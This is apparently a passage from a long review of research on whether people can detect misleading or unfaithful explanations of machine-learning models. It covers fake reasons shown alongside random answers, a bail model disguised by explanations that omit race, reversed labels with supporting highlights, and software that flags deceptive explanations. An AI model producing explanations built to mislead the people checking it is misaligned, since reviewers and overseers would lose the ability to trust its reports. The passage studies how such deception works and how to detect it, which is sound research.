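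Real models are not so arbitrary. If the reviewer knows that the model adds a fixed number of points for each input, a single explanation that lists the points reveals almost the whole model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turn this contrast into theorems. They start with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the actual model *f* might be. Seeing the output for a case *x*₀ rules some of them out, and seeing the explanation $\mathcal{E}$ may rule out more:

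$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g, x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f, x_0)\}$$

Both banks' models remain in the smaller set because they share an output and an explanation. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the smaller set is also less complex, where complexity measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, but it is for trees with only a few levels. Counterfactual explanations, which describe an input change that would alter the output, are informative if the output can't change too abruptly. A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds for a neighbourhood of similar cases.

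Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such assurances, current explanations of single cases are "meaningless". That is too strong in the case of the man who was refused the loan. If he correctly learns that he would have got it without the default, that is useful to him, even though he still knows almost nothing else about the model. The conclusion is more persuasive against premise 4, which treats the reviewed cases as evidence about the model.

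Checking a provider's honesty is difficult even with many explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who sees many cases with their decisions and explanations, but has no other access to the model. They treat each explanation as a simple rule for a neighbourhood around its case. The auditor tests the rule against the model's decisions on other cases in that neighbourhood, so the number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the neighbourhood's size. If an explanation applies to one payment in 100,000, a file of 1,000 payments will contain on average 0.01 payments to test it on. A rule such as "Refuse if the applicant has a past default" is much easier to test because it applies to every applicant.

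Neighbourhoods can be extremely small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three nested spheres, where the model labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any explanation with a straight boundary either misclassifies at least a sixth of its neighbourhood or covers at most 3^(1−*d*) of the data, where *d* is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, and the analysis leaves out SHAP, whose values do not correspond to a clear neighbourhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also stress that an explanation could pass their check and still mislead in some other way. They think the only solution is an auditor with more access to the model.

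*XAudit* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of explanations as an aid to auditing. In its experiments, every type of explanation significantly reduced the average number of queries an audit required. But reviewers are supposed to catch incorrect explanations, and the paper leaves auditing with those to future work.

### Predicting a model and changing its output

People might learn more from explanations than these arguments imply. One test of understanding is whether a person can predict the model's output for a new case. Arora and colleagues gave this test to 173 crowd workers, using the hotel-review models. Participants read a review, guessed whether the model had classified it as genuine or fake, and then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence or change its answer. They saw the model's response after each edit.

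Each participant edited 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with a test after every two training reviews. Some participants saw explanations while editing the training reviews, but nobody saw them during the tests, so the experiment measured what people had learned from explanations and could apply without them.

One of the two models was BERT, a neural language model. Some participants saw highlights from LIME, and others saw highlights from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how the output responds as the input moves from a neutral starting point to the actual text. Two other groups saw highlights from a simple linear model that Arora and colleagues had trained to copy BERT's answers. One of these groups also received a list of 40 words that the linear model associated most strongly with genuine or fake reviews.

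| Explanation during training | Correct guesses of BERT's output | Answers changed, training | Answers changed, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the linear copy | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| Highlights from the copy, and 40 words | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Random guessing would give about 50%, and no explanation significantly improved on having none. Over 40% of participants' edits were to the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, so they had not ignored the highlights. Integrated gradients helped people change BERT's answers while the highlights were visible, but the benefit disappeared in the tests. The list of words, which describes the model as a whole, had a lasting effect. This supports the argument that explanations of single cases, even taken together,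 don't provide the same knowledge.

The second model was linear, adding up a weight for each word, and its explanations showed the actual weights. Participants with explanations still guessed its output correctly only 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those without. During training, participants with explanations changed the model's answer in 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for those without, but in the tests the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Those with explanations did lower the model's confidence slightly more in the tests, by an average of 8.9 points compared with 5.9. The paper reports this difference as significant at the 5% level in its text, but only at the 10% level in its table of results.

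These participants were new to the task, which Arora and colleagues chose partly because people have few preconceptions about fake reviews. A fraud analyst with years of experience might learn more, but predicting a model's decisions correctly would not prove that the analyst understood it. A reviewer who believed the postal model relied on past defaults would predict 98 of its 100 decisions correctly. Editing is a better test here, because the reviewer would remove an applicant's default and see the model refuse him again.

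### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with a false belief. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) studied this with 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw explanations of models that predicted disease risk from seven measurements, such as age and glucose. The models were simple enough for the researchers to ensure that every explanation was faithful.

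Each participant saw four explanations and judged two statements about each one as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it didn't show. For example, one explanation was a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall. One statement about it was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart didn't show whether raising a measurement would raise or lower the risk.

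| Explanation | Correct about what it showed |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself, as a formula or tree | 50% |

Participants' highest score for recognising what could not be inferred from an explanation was 39%, for the counterfactual, compared with 33% for random answers. They were reluctant to answer "cannot infer", choosing it fewer than two times on average although it was correct for four of the eight statements. Those who did well at identifying what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what could not be inferred, so teaching reviewers to read a chart may not stop them from reading too much into it.

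People who drew an unsupported conclusion from the bar chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer". For the other two explanations, there was no significant difference in confidence.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people find easy to understand are more likely to mislead them. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants found the map and the bar chart easiest to understand, and misread them significantly more often than the counterfactual. But they found the model itself hard to understand, and in the main statistical analysis it was not significantly better than the map or the chart at preventing false conclusions. The overall error rate is a bigger concern for premise 2 than how the explanations rank, because a reviewer who misreads a faithful explanation can't catch the mistake by finding a fault in the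 explanation.

### Hits, false alarms and rare errors

Measuring how well reviewers detect misleading explanations requires two numbers. The hit rate is the share of misleading explanations that they flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones that they flag. Both are needed because a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. The two rates come from signal detection theory, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs.

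Together, the two rates distinguish skill from readiness to flag. Suppose Anna flags 60% of misleading explanations and 10% of sound ones, while Ben flags 85% and 31%. Ben catches more, but only because he flags more of everything. The standard measure of skill is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. It comes to about 1.5 for both of them. For the two banks it would be zero, because identical screens give a reviewer the same chance of flagging the faithful explanation as the unfaithful one.

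These rates apply to a reviewer working with a particular screen. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changing what they were told beforehand, or how the screen presented the information, significantly affected how well they found errors.

Trust ratings are easier to collect, but they can't replace these measures. Suppose an experiment shows equal numbers of sound and misleading explanations and asks for trust on a scale from 1 to 7. One person gives every explanation a 4, while another gives the sound ones a 7 and the misleading ones a 1. Both average 4, although only the second person can tell sound explanations from misleading ones. An average that rises when explanations are added is just as ambiguous, since people may also trust the misleading ones more.

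Even a fairly skilled reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if misleading explanations are rare. Take 1,000 reviewed cases, of which 50 have misleading explanations. Anna catches 60% of the 50, which is 30, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. Only 30 of her 125 flags, or 24%, are correct. The result depends heavily on how common misleading explanations are:

| Misleading explanations in 1,000 cases | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
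|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 5 | 3 | 99.5 | 3% |

Anna's flags would look reliable in an experiment where half the explanations are misleading. But if only 5 in 1,000 are misleading in her actual work, a senior colleague would have to investigate more than 100 of her flags to find three real problems.

Anna's decision not to flag a case is also informative. With 50 misleading explanations, she leaves 875 cases unflagged, and 20 of them (2.3%) have misleading explanations, compared with 5% of all cases before the review. An explanation she approves is therefore about half as likely to be misleading as one she hasn't reviewed. If her hit rate were the same as her false-alarm rate, the unflagged cases would be as risky as the flagged ones, however many she reviewed.

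A bank that has only Anna's record cannot tell how much her approval is worth. Her 125 flags could mean that 50 explanations were misleading, or that all of them were sound and she wrongly flagged 12.5%. To measure her hit rate, someone has to test her on explanations already known to be misleading and count how many she flags.

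## Experiments with false or altered explanations

Researchers can easily produce explanations they know to be misleading, and several teams have shown them to law students, crowd workers and university students. Participants said whether they would use the model, whether its answer was right or how often it would be right, and the researchers inferred the explanation's effect from these responses. None of the teams had participants flag the misleading explanations, which a test of Anna would do.

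### A bail model that uses race

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must wait in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail to test whether a misleading explanation could lead people to accept a bad model. They call their 47 participants domain experts, but the participants were law students. Sixteen said they had in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the other 31 said they had at least some familiarity.

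The students first marked which of the 37 facts recorded about each defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were the clearest exclusions, and the facts they most wanted included were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and left out the two facts the students most wanted. The model was a short list of if-then rules that a person could read, and it was right on about 83% of new cases.

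They also generated three other lists of rules to explain this model. In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail record and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
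| First explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Fidelity hardly varied, so it can't account for the difference. The students' comments were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The first explanation was unfaithful too. It showed the model using two facts that it never used, yet nearly everyone who saw it reached the right verdict. The students were judging whether the rules were acceptable, and this worked as long as the explanation showed the objectionable inputs.

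Each percentage is based on about ten people. The figures of 9.1% and 88% fit 1 of 11 students and 8 of 9. If those were the counts, chance would produce such a wide gap less than once in 1,000 tries. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain, but its size isn't, since 88% would have been about 67% if two students had answered differently. The question's wording may also have contributed to the result, because it introduced each explanation as the product of "state-of-the-art ML". Lakkaraju and Bastani warned the students that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but everyone got the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether it made anyone more careful.

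The remaining six students could query the explanation, for example to ask how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the likely reason is that a question about race brings race back onto the screen. This works only if the student thinks to ask and the software answers truthfully.

This experiment measured trust in a model, and nobody had to say whether the explanation was accurate.

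### Good reasons for random answers

While the bail students judged a model as a whole, participants in *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) judged single answers. The researchers chose tasks in which people would find it hard to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The 162 participants, recruited through professional networks and channels such as a faculty newsletter, believed a system called SAL3 was helping them label data. They had to decide whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day somewhere in Australia, or whether a water sample was safe to drink.

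SAL3 picked its answers at random, and the researchers selected cases so that exactly half of the answers were right. One group saw only the answers, while the other also saw a reason for each. For example, one reason given for a person's low risk of a stroke was that 86.36% of people with similar values were also at low risk. When fewer than 60% of similar cases supported the answer, the software instead listed a few facts that supposedly would have changed the answer if they had been different.

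Sadeghi and colleagues say that the information in these reasons was not fabricated. The percentages did come from real data, but SAL3 did not use them to reach its answers. The second kind of reason was false, because SAL3 used no facts about the case. Switching between the two kinds of reason also hid weak evidence, since participants never saw a percentage below 60%.

Each participant gave an answer, said how confident they were, saw SAL3's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Participants' first answers differed from SAL3's 473 times. In those cases, seeing a reason roughly doubled the odds of switching to SAL3's answer (an odds ratio of 2.18). In the fitted model, a typical participant switched about 37% of the time without a reason and about 56% with one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the real effect could be tiny or very large. People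 who saw reasons were also more confident in their final answers and more willing to say they trusted the system.

Participants' confidence in their own first answer mattered a great deal:

| Confidence in own answer | Switched, no reason shown | Switched, reason shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not confident | about 71% | about 87% |
| Fairly confident | under 25% | over 50% |
| Confident | about 10% | about 14% |

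The effect of reasons did not differ reliably between confidence levels in the statistical test, so the striking jump in the middle row may be noise.

SAL3 was right half the time, so participants who had been guessing lost no accuracy on average by following it. The harm was that participants became more confident and trusting without good reason. A clinic or water company that relied on people with such unjustified confidence and trust would be worse informed than it realised.

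Because the experiment had no group with genuine explanations and no easy tasks, it can't show whether misleading reasons persuade people more than genuine ones do, or whether task difficulty made people vulnerable. Every reason shown was false, so there was no false-alarm rate to measure either. The general result does fit earlier work. Sadeghi and colleagues cite several studies in which trust rose with random or placebo explanations, including a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues on "placebic" explanations.

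### Boxes on ears and boxes on grass

*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) shows that giving just any reason isn't enough to make people trust a system more. If it were, a reviewer would be useless as a check on explanations. In the experiment, sixty students looked at 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. The labels were right 95% of the time for some students and 70% for others.

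Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes over the parts of the animal that a person would use to recognise it, such as the ears and snout. A third group saw boxes over the background or over nondescript patches of fur. Before the experiment, Nourani and colleagues had 14 people rate the boxes and revised or dropped any box for which fewer than 80% of the ratings matched the intended category.

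Next, the students predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new, unlabeled pictures right, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen the senseless boxes expected significantly more errors than either of the other groups, and their accuracy estimates were significantly lower than those of students who had seen no boxes. Seeing sensible boxes did not raise the students' opinion of the classifier.

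Students who had seen the classifier succeed 95% of the time expected it to do worse if its reasons made no sense to them. This is surprising, because they had much better evidence of its accuracy than the boxes provided. They could tell a cat from a dog, and they had just watched it label 40 pictures.

The students' lower ratings don't show that they had caught the bad explanations, because there was no classifier to explain. The researchers had chosen the labels and drawn all of the boxes by hand, so a box on the ears was just as fictitious as a box on the grass, but the students marked the system down only for boxes on the grass.

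Nourani and colleagues point out that with a real classifier, the senseless boxes might be the faithful ones, since a model can rely on a patch of grass. People could still be right to think poorly of such a model, because a dog detector that depends on grass may fail when the dog is on a carpet.

With three kinds of explanation and two levels of accuracy, the study had only about ten students per combination. It measured how accurate they thought the system was, which is related to trust but isn't the same. In another experiment from 2019, Papenmeier and colleagues varied both accuracy and the fidelity of explanations. According to the summary by Schneider and colleagues, both affected trust, but accuracy mattered more than the quality of the explanation.

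### Wrong answers with support

Reviewers are there mainly for the cases a model gets wrong, and two experiments gave people wrong answers together with explanations that supported them.

Schneider and colleagues used film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the United States, then removed anyone who had spent less than five seconds per question or had given the same answer every time, which left 140. Each worker judged 25 reviews. Some reviews appeared with the network's own label and highlights on the words that supported it. For others, the researchers reversed the label and highlighted the words that supported the new one. Most reviews contain both praise and criticism. The example in the paper calls the film enjoyable and later describes one actor as "grossly miscast".

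The workers rated their agreement that the classification was correct from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for the original labels and 3.58 for the reversed ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Both averages are above the midpoint of 3, so the workers leaned towards accepting even the reversed labels. Schneider and colleagues conclude that most individuals may often be fooled, but that people can "collectively detect" deceptive explanations.

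The second half of that conclusion promises less than it seems to. Suppose that individual ratings typically varied by 1.2 points around their average, which is an assumed figure. A difference of 0.16 points then gives one worker a skill, or *d′*, of 0.16 / 1.2 = 0.13. Averaging the ratings of *n* independent people multiplies this by the square root of *n*. To reach Anna's *d′* of 1.5 would therefore take

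$$n = \left(\frac{1.5}{0.16/1.2}\right)^2 \approx 127$$

people for every review. A bank usually puts one analyst on a payment.

The experiment also doesn't show why so many workers accepted reversed labels, because no group saw reversed labels without highlights. The highlights may have persuaded people, or people may not have read the reviews properly. A worker who spent six seconds on each question would have stayed in the sample. The question was also about the label, so someone who read the review and ignored the highlights could have answered it perfectly.

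In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), Pafla, Larson and Hancock asked 136 participants to judge whether an AI's answers to reading questions were correct. Each participant saw eight short passages, each with a question and an answer, and four of the answers were wrong. One passage explains that Genghis Khan received the title "Khagan" after his death and was also posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty. The question was which title he received posthumously, and the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The words highlighted in the passage included "posthumously declared", which are right beside the wrong answer and look highly relevant.

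Participants believed that all the answers and explanations came from an AI, but some came from people. The researchers had first asked 40 other participants to answer questions and either highlight the words that supported their answers or write down their reasons. Other groups in the main experiment saw highlights computed from the language model BERT by one of two attribution methods, or short texts by ChatGPT. The researchers told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong, and its texts were not based on BERT's workings. Comparison groups saw a highlight on the answer alone, a sentence from the passage that supported the answer, or no explanation.

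People found the human highlights more helpful than the ones computed from BERT, even though the human highlights showed how a person had read the passage and contained no information about BERT. The two kinds overlapped little, by between 16% and 24% on the words that people had marked.

Explanations that were helpful in this sense did not make people more accurate. Performance did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. Highlights from integrated gradients, one of the two attribution methods, got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw them made the most correct judgements. Pafla and colleagues also report that people without any explanation did better than those who saw human highlights, ChatGPT's texts or the other computed highlights. With as few as 15 people in a group, these rankings could easily change if the study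 were repeated. More generally, participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse.

That correlation is partly due to the experiment's design. When half of the answers are wrong, it helps to be suspicious. A participant who rejected every answer would have scored 50% here, but would score only 5% with a system that is right 95% of the time. Poor performance could also have led to trust, rather than the reverse, since someone who misses the errors has no reason to be suspicious.

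Participants rated explanations of correct answers as more helpful, higher in quality and less effortful to use than explanations of incorrect ones. They could see the passage and check the answer against it. Pafla and colleagues suspect that people also compare the highlights with their own idea of which words matter, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. For the question about Genghis Khan, a person who made the same mistake about the passage as the AI would find the highlights excellent.

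### Software that looks for altered explanations

Schneider and colleagues also tested whether software could find the explanations they had altered. They trained a neural network on examples they had marked as truthful or deceptive, giving it the text, the reported label and each word's weight in the explanation. In some examples, they had reversed the reported label. In others, the label was right, but they had left influential words out of the explanation or distorted the weights at random.

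Accuracy depended on how much the explanations had been altered. It rarely exceeded 60% for very slight alterations, where guessing would give 50%, but exceeded 90% once the alterations passed a certain size. The paper's summary gives over 80% for seemingly minor deception, given enough knowledge of the field, which here came from the labeled examples. The software often still beat guessing when 32% of the training examples were mislabeled.

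These results don't show that software is better than people at detecting deceptive explanations, because the two had different training and tasks. The software learned from examples marked as truthful or deceptive and had to identify deception, while the crowd workers had no training and had to say whether a film review was positive. The workers never saw a correct label with an altered explanation, so there is no human score to compare with the software's results on those cases. The training examples are also hard to get in practice, because someone has to know what the model actually did to mark an explanation as truthful. A bank that knows this can check the explanation on the screen directly.

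A second method needs no marked examples. The researchers trained 35 models to imitate the decisions of the suspect one and computed an explanation from each imitation. If the suspect's explanations differ from the imitations' by much more than the imitations differ among themselves, something may be wrong. Suppose a deceiver multiplies each weight *a* by a random factor between 1 − *k* and 1 + *k*. This adds, on average,

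$$\frac{a^2k^2}{3}$$

to the squared gap between that weight and the average of the imitations. If the imitations already disagree by more than that, the deception is lost among their disagreements.

On film reviews, the method reliably caught every deceptive model when *k* was 0.8, but below that it missed at least the hardest one. For the payment in the first example, *k* = 0.8 means that "new device, +0.30" could appear as anything from 0.06 to 0.54, and an analyst would read those two numbers very differently. The method was much better at finding omitted words and reliably caught even small omissions. In both cases the imitations have to resemble the suspect model, so whoever runs the check must know roughly what kind of model it is.

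### What the participants could judge

The experiments with people differ in what they measured, and only two of them measured detection of any kind.

| Study | What participants judged | Could they check the output themselves? | What this measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | Whether to deploy a model | No individual outputs shown | Trust |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Whether to switch to the system's answer | Hardly | Reliance and trust |
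| Nourani and colleagues | How often the system would be right | Yes, easily | Perceived accuracy |
| Schneider and colleagues | Whether the label was correct | Yes, by reading the review | Detection of wrong outputs |
| Pafla and colleagues | Whether the answer was correct | Yes, by reading the passage | Detection of wrong outputs, and trust |

No participant in these experiments had to say whether an explanation accurately described the model. The experiments therefore did not directly test Premise 2, that a reviewer would notice an unfaithful explanation, and they provide no measure of how often reviewers would notice one.

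In all of these experiments, people responded to plausibility. The law students accepted rules that left out race, Nourani's students accepted boxes on ears, and Pafla's participants preferred highlights made by a person. In each case the preferred explanation was no more faithful than the alternative, and in the bail experiment it was less faithful than showing the model itself.

Less evidence supports the idea that people are harder to mislead when they can judge the task for themselves. Sadeghi and colleagues propose it to reconcile conflicting results about explanations and trust. They argue that when a task is easy, people judge the system by its answers and pay little attention to its reasons. Their experiment covered only hard tasks with misleading reasons, so it could not compare easy tasks with hard ones. Confident participants did switch less often, but their confidence does not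 show that they could judge the task.

The other experiments give mixed evidence on whether people judge explanations better when they can do the task themselves. Pafla's participants could consult the passage, and they rated the explanations of wrong answers lower. But most people can tell whether a film review is positive, yet Schneider's crowd workers hardly distinguished true labels from reversed ones. Nourani's students could easily tell cats from dogs, and senseless boxes still changed their estimates of the system's accuracy. The idea is reasonable, and an experiment that varied only the difficulty of the task could settle it.

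Being able to judge the task may help a reviewer catch wrong outputs, but it doesn't help them notice a false reason for a correct output, such as the analyst's case of real fraud that the explanation attributed to the wrong inputs. Schneider's workers saw false highlights only with reversed labels. Of these experiments, Nourani and colleagues' came closest to testing this case, with a set of pictures that had a correct label and an invented box over the animal's ears or snout. When asked how well the boxes explained the computer's answer, students rated these well above the boxes on the background.

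## Experiments with accurate explanations of flawed models

If the bank with the postal model had displayed the true reason, "refused because of the applicant's address", Premise 1 would hold, and the reviewer would only have to recognise that the reason was bad. The first experiments suggested that this is much easier than detecting a false reason. In later experiments, people missed serious flaws even when shown an accurate explanation, and one kind of accurate explanation made some flaws harder to catch.

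### Wolves, huskies and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 training photos, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning saw ten photos with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it distinguished huskies from wolves. Then they saw the same photos with LIME's explanations, which marked the parts of each photo that had contributed to the answer, and answered both questions again.

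| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Most of the students distrusted the classifier from the start, so the explanations could change few minds about trust. The explanations had a larger effect on what the students noticed. If nobody changed in the opposite direction, 13 students newly mentioned snow and seven lost their trust. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 13 changes about snow would go the same way by chance about once in 4,000 tries, and all seven changes in trust about once in 64. But there was no control group, so some students might have thought of snow simply because they looked at the photos again and answered the same question twice.

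The flaw was also easy to find. Half of the photos had snow in them, both errors suggested that the classifier relied on it, and one question was directly about how the classifier worked. Recognizing this as a flaw required no training, since snow isn't part of a wolf.

Two other experiments in the same paper used crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning. The classifier in both experiments sorted online messages into Christian and atheist ones, and had learned to rely on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. The classifier was right on 94.0% of test messages from the same collection, but on only 57.3% of web pages about the two subjects. A second version, trained after Ribeiro and colleagues had removed many of the misleading words, was right on 88.6% of the test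 messages and 69.0% of the web pages.

In one experiment, workers compared explanations from the two versions of the classifier side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. They usually chose correctly, whereas going by the test scores would have meant picking the worse version. In the other experiment, workers crossed out words in the explanations that they thought shouldn't matter, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took each sequence of workers about 11 minutes in total, the classifier did much better on the web pages.

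People can therefore use an accurate explanation to find a flaw, at least when the explanation includes something plainly irrelevant to the question. The workers who chose between two versions also had a better model to compare with, which a reviewer in a bank or hospital rarely has.

### Flaws that nobody suspects

The students had snow in five of their ten photos. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when people don't know what to look for. In their example, an engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays, but she doesn't know that it relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with it.

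The researchers built such models on purpose, for X-rays of hands and knees and for photos of ten dog breeds. In the hand X-rays, which the model sorted into five age groups, they put a hospital tag on the training images of children before puberty. In other versions they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. To make sure that a model *f* really relied on the signal, they added it to images *x* that the model had not put in the target group *j*, and counted how many moved there:

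$$\text{spurious score} = \Pr_{x:\,f(x)\neq j}\,[\,f(x\text{ with the signal added}) = j\,]$$

They called a model flawed if the score was above 0.85 and sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and group.

Next, they measured how closely the highlights from four attribution methods matched the signal's location. On this scale, identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. For the tag, the averages ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, so the highlights often revealed it. For the blurred background, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.35.

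The highlights also covered the tag when the model did not use it. On the dog photos, the simplest of the four methods matched the tag slightly better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). Some of these explanations were unfaithful, so an engineer who saw a highlighted tag could not be sure that the model used it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect a flaw will mostly look at images that don't contain the signal. The researchers compared the flawed model's highlights on such images with the sound model's. In the tag experiments, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations don't reveal an unknown flaw. By their own rule of thumb, a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, so most of the explanations did differ between the two models. But the engineer has only one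 model, so she can't know that a sound one would have produced different highlights, and a highlight can't point to a tag that isn't in the picture.

The researchers then tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. Some participants saw only the classifier's predictions. Others also saw highlights, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or concept scores. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on something the user chooses to test, such as floppy ears or a hospital tag, and the user has to supply example images of it.

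The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlights | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues count only a rating below the midpoint as a rejection. By that standard, participants rejected the flawed models only when they had both a warning and concept scores. The standard is sensible for deployment decisions, since a hospital might well deploy a model that its engineers rated 3, the midpoint.

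The table does show a weaker effect. Without a warning, people who saw highlights or concept scores rated the flawed model a point lower than the sound one, while people who saw only predictions rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people uneasy without convincing them. Influential training images lowered the rating of the sound model too, which looks more like general suspicion than detection of the flaw. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, so a difference of one point could come from a few people.

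The good result for concept scores depends on knowing which concept to test. Someone who never thinks of hospital tags won't request a score for them, and the scores for other concepts did not reveal the flaw. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations to confirm a suspicion about a visible signal, which is a much narrower job than reviewers have.

This conclusion is disputed. The subtitle of *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) states that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a way to compare all types of explanation methods on this task. A high score would mean that the explanations of a flawed model contain some trace of the flaw. Only an experiment with people can show whether a person would notice that trace.

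### Five decisions about credit cards

The largest experiment of this kind comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults from an online panel to judge five decisions on credit card applications. Participants imagined being the applicant. They read a profile, which they were to treat as true, then a message from the lender with the decision and an explanation. They could accept the decision, challenge it or say they didn't know. They knew the lender's algorithm could make errors, and they earned money for each correct answer.

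The algorithm was a small decision tree that the researchers built from real credit files to predict whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. It correctly accepted one applicant and refused another. The other three refusals were wrong, each for a different reason.

- **Wrong input data.** The message listed a debt collection account, but according to the profile the applicant had none.
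- **Overreliance on one input.** The applicant earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the credit limit. The algorithm refused the application because of one debt collection account and considered nothing else.
- **Neglect of a relevant input.** The applicant earned £280,000. The algorithm refused the application after considering debt collection accounts, late payments and two figures about existing credit, but never looked at income.

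Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. The first listed all six pieces of data available to the algorithm, with the source of each and its average among past applicants, but didn't indicate which ones the algorithm had used. The second listed only the inputs the algorithm had used and showed how important each was and whether it had helped or hurt the application. The third combined the two, giving averages and sources for the inputs the algorithm had used. The fourth added the exact rule, such as refusing anyone with a debt collection account in the last 24 months.

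Belton and colleagues did not include a group that saw no explanation, because they thought people's judgments of a decision would be uninformative if they were told nothing about how the lender had made it. The results therefore show which explanations worked better than others, but not whether any worked better than no explanation.

| | Available data | Inputs used | Combination | Combination and rule |
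|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged wrong input data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged overreliance | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged neglect | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| All five decisions judged correctly, on average | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Felt confident about disagreeing | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

Nearly everyone caught the wrong data, and explanations that covered only the inputs the algorithm used helped slightly. The same explanations made people worse at catching the other two errors, which were flaws in the algorithm's logic. The group that knew the most about how the algorithm worked did worst.

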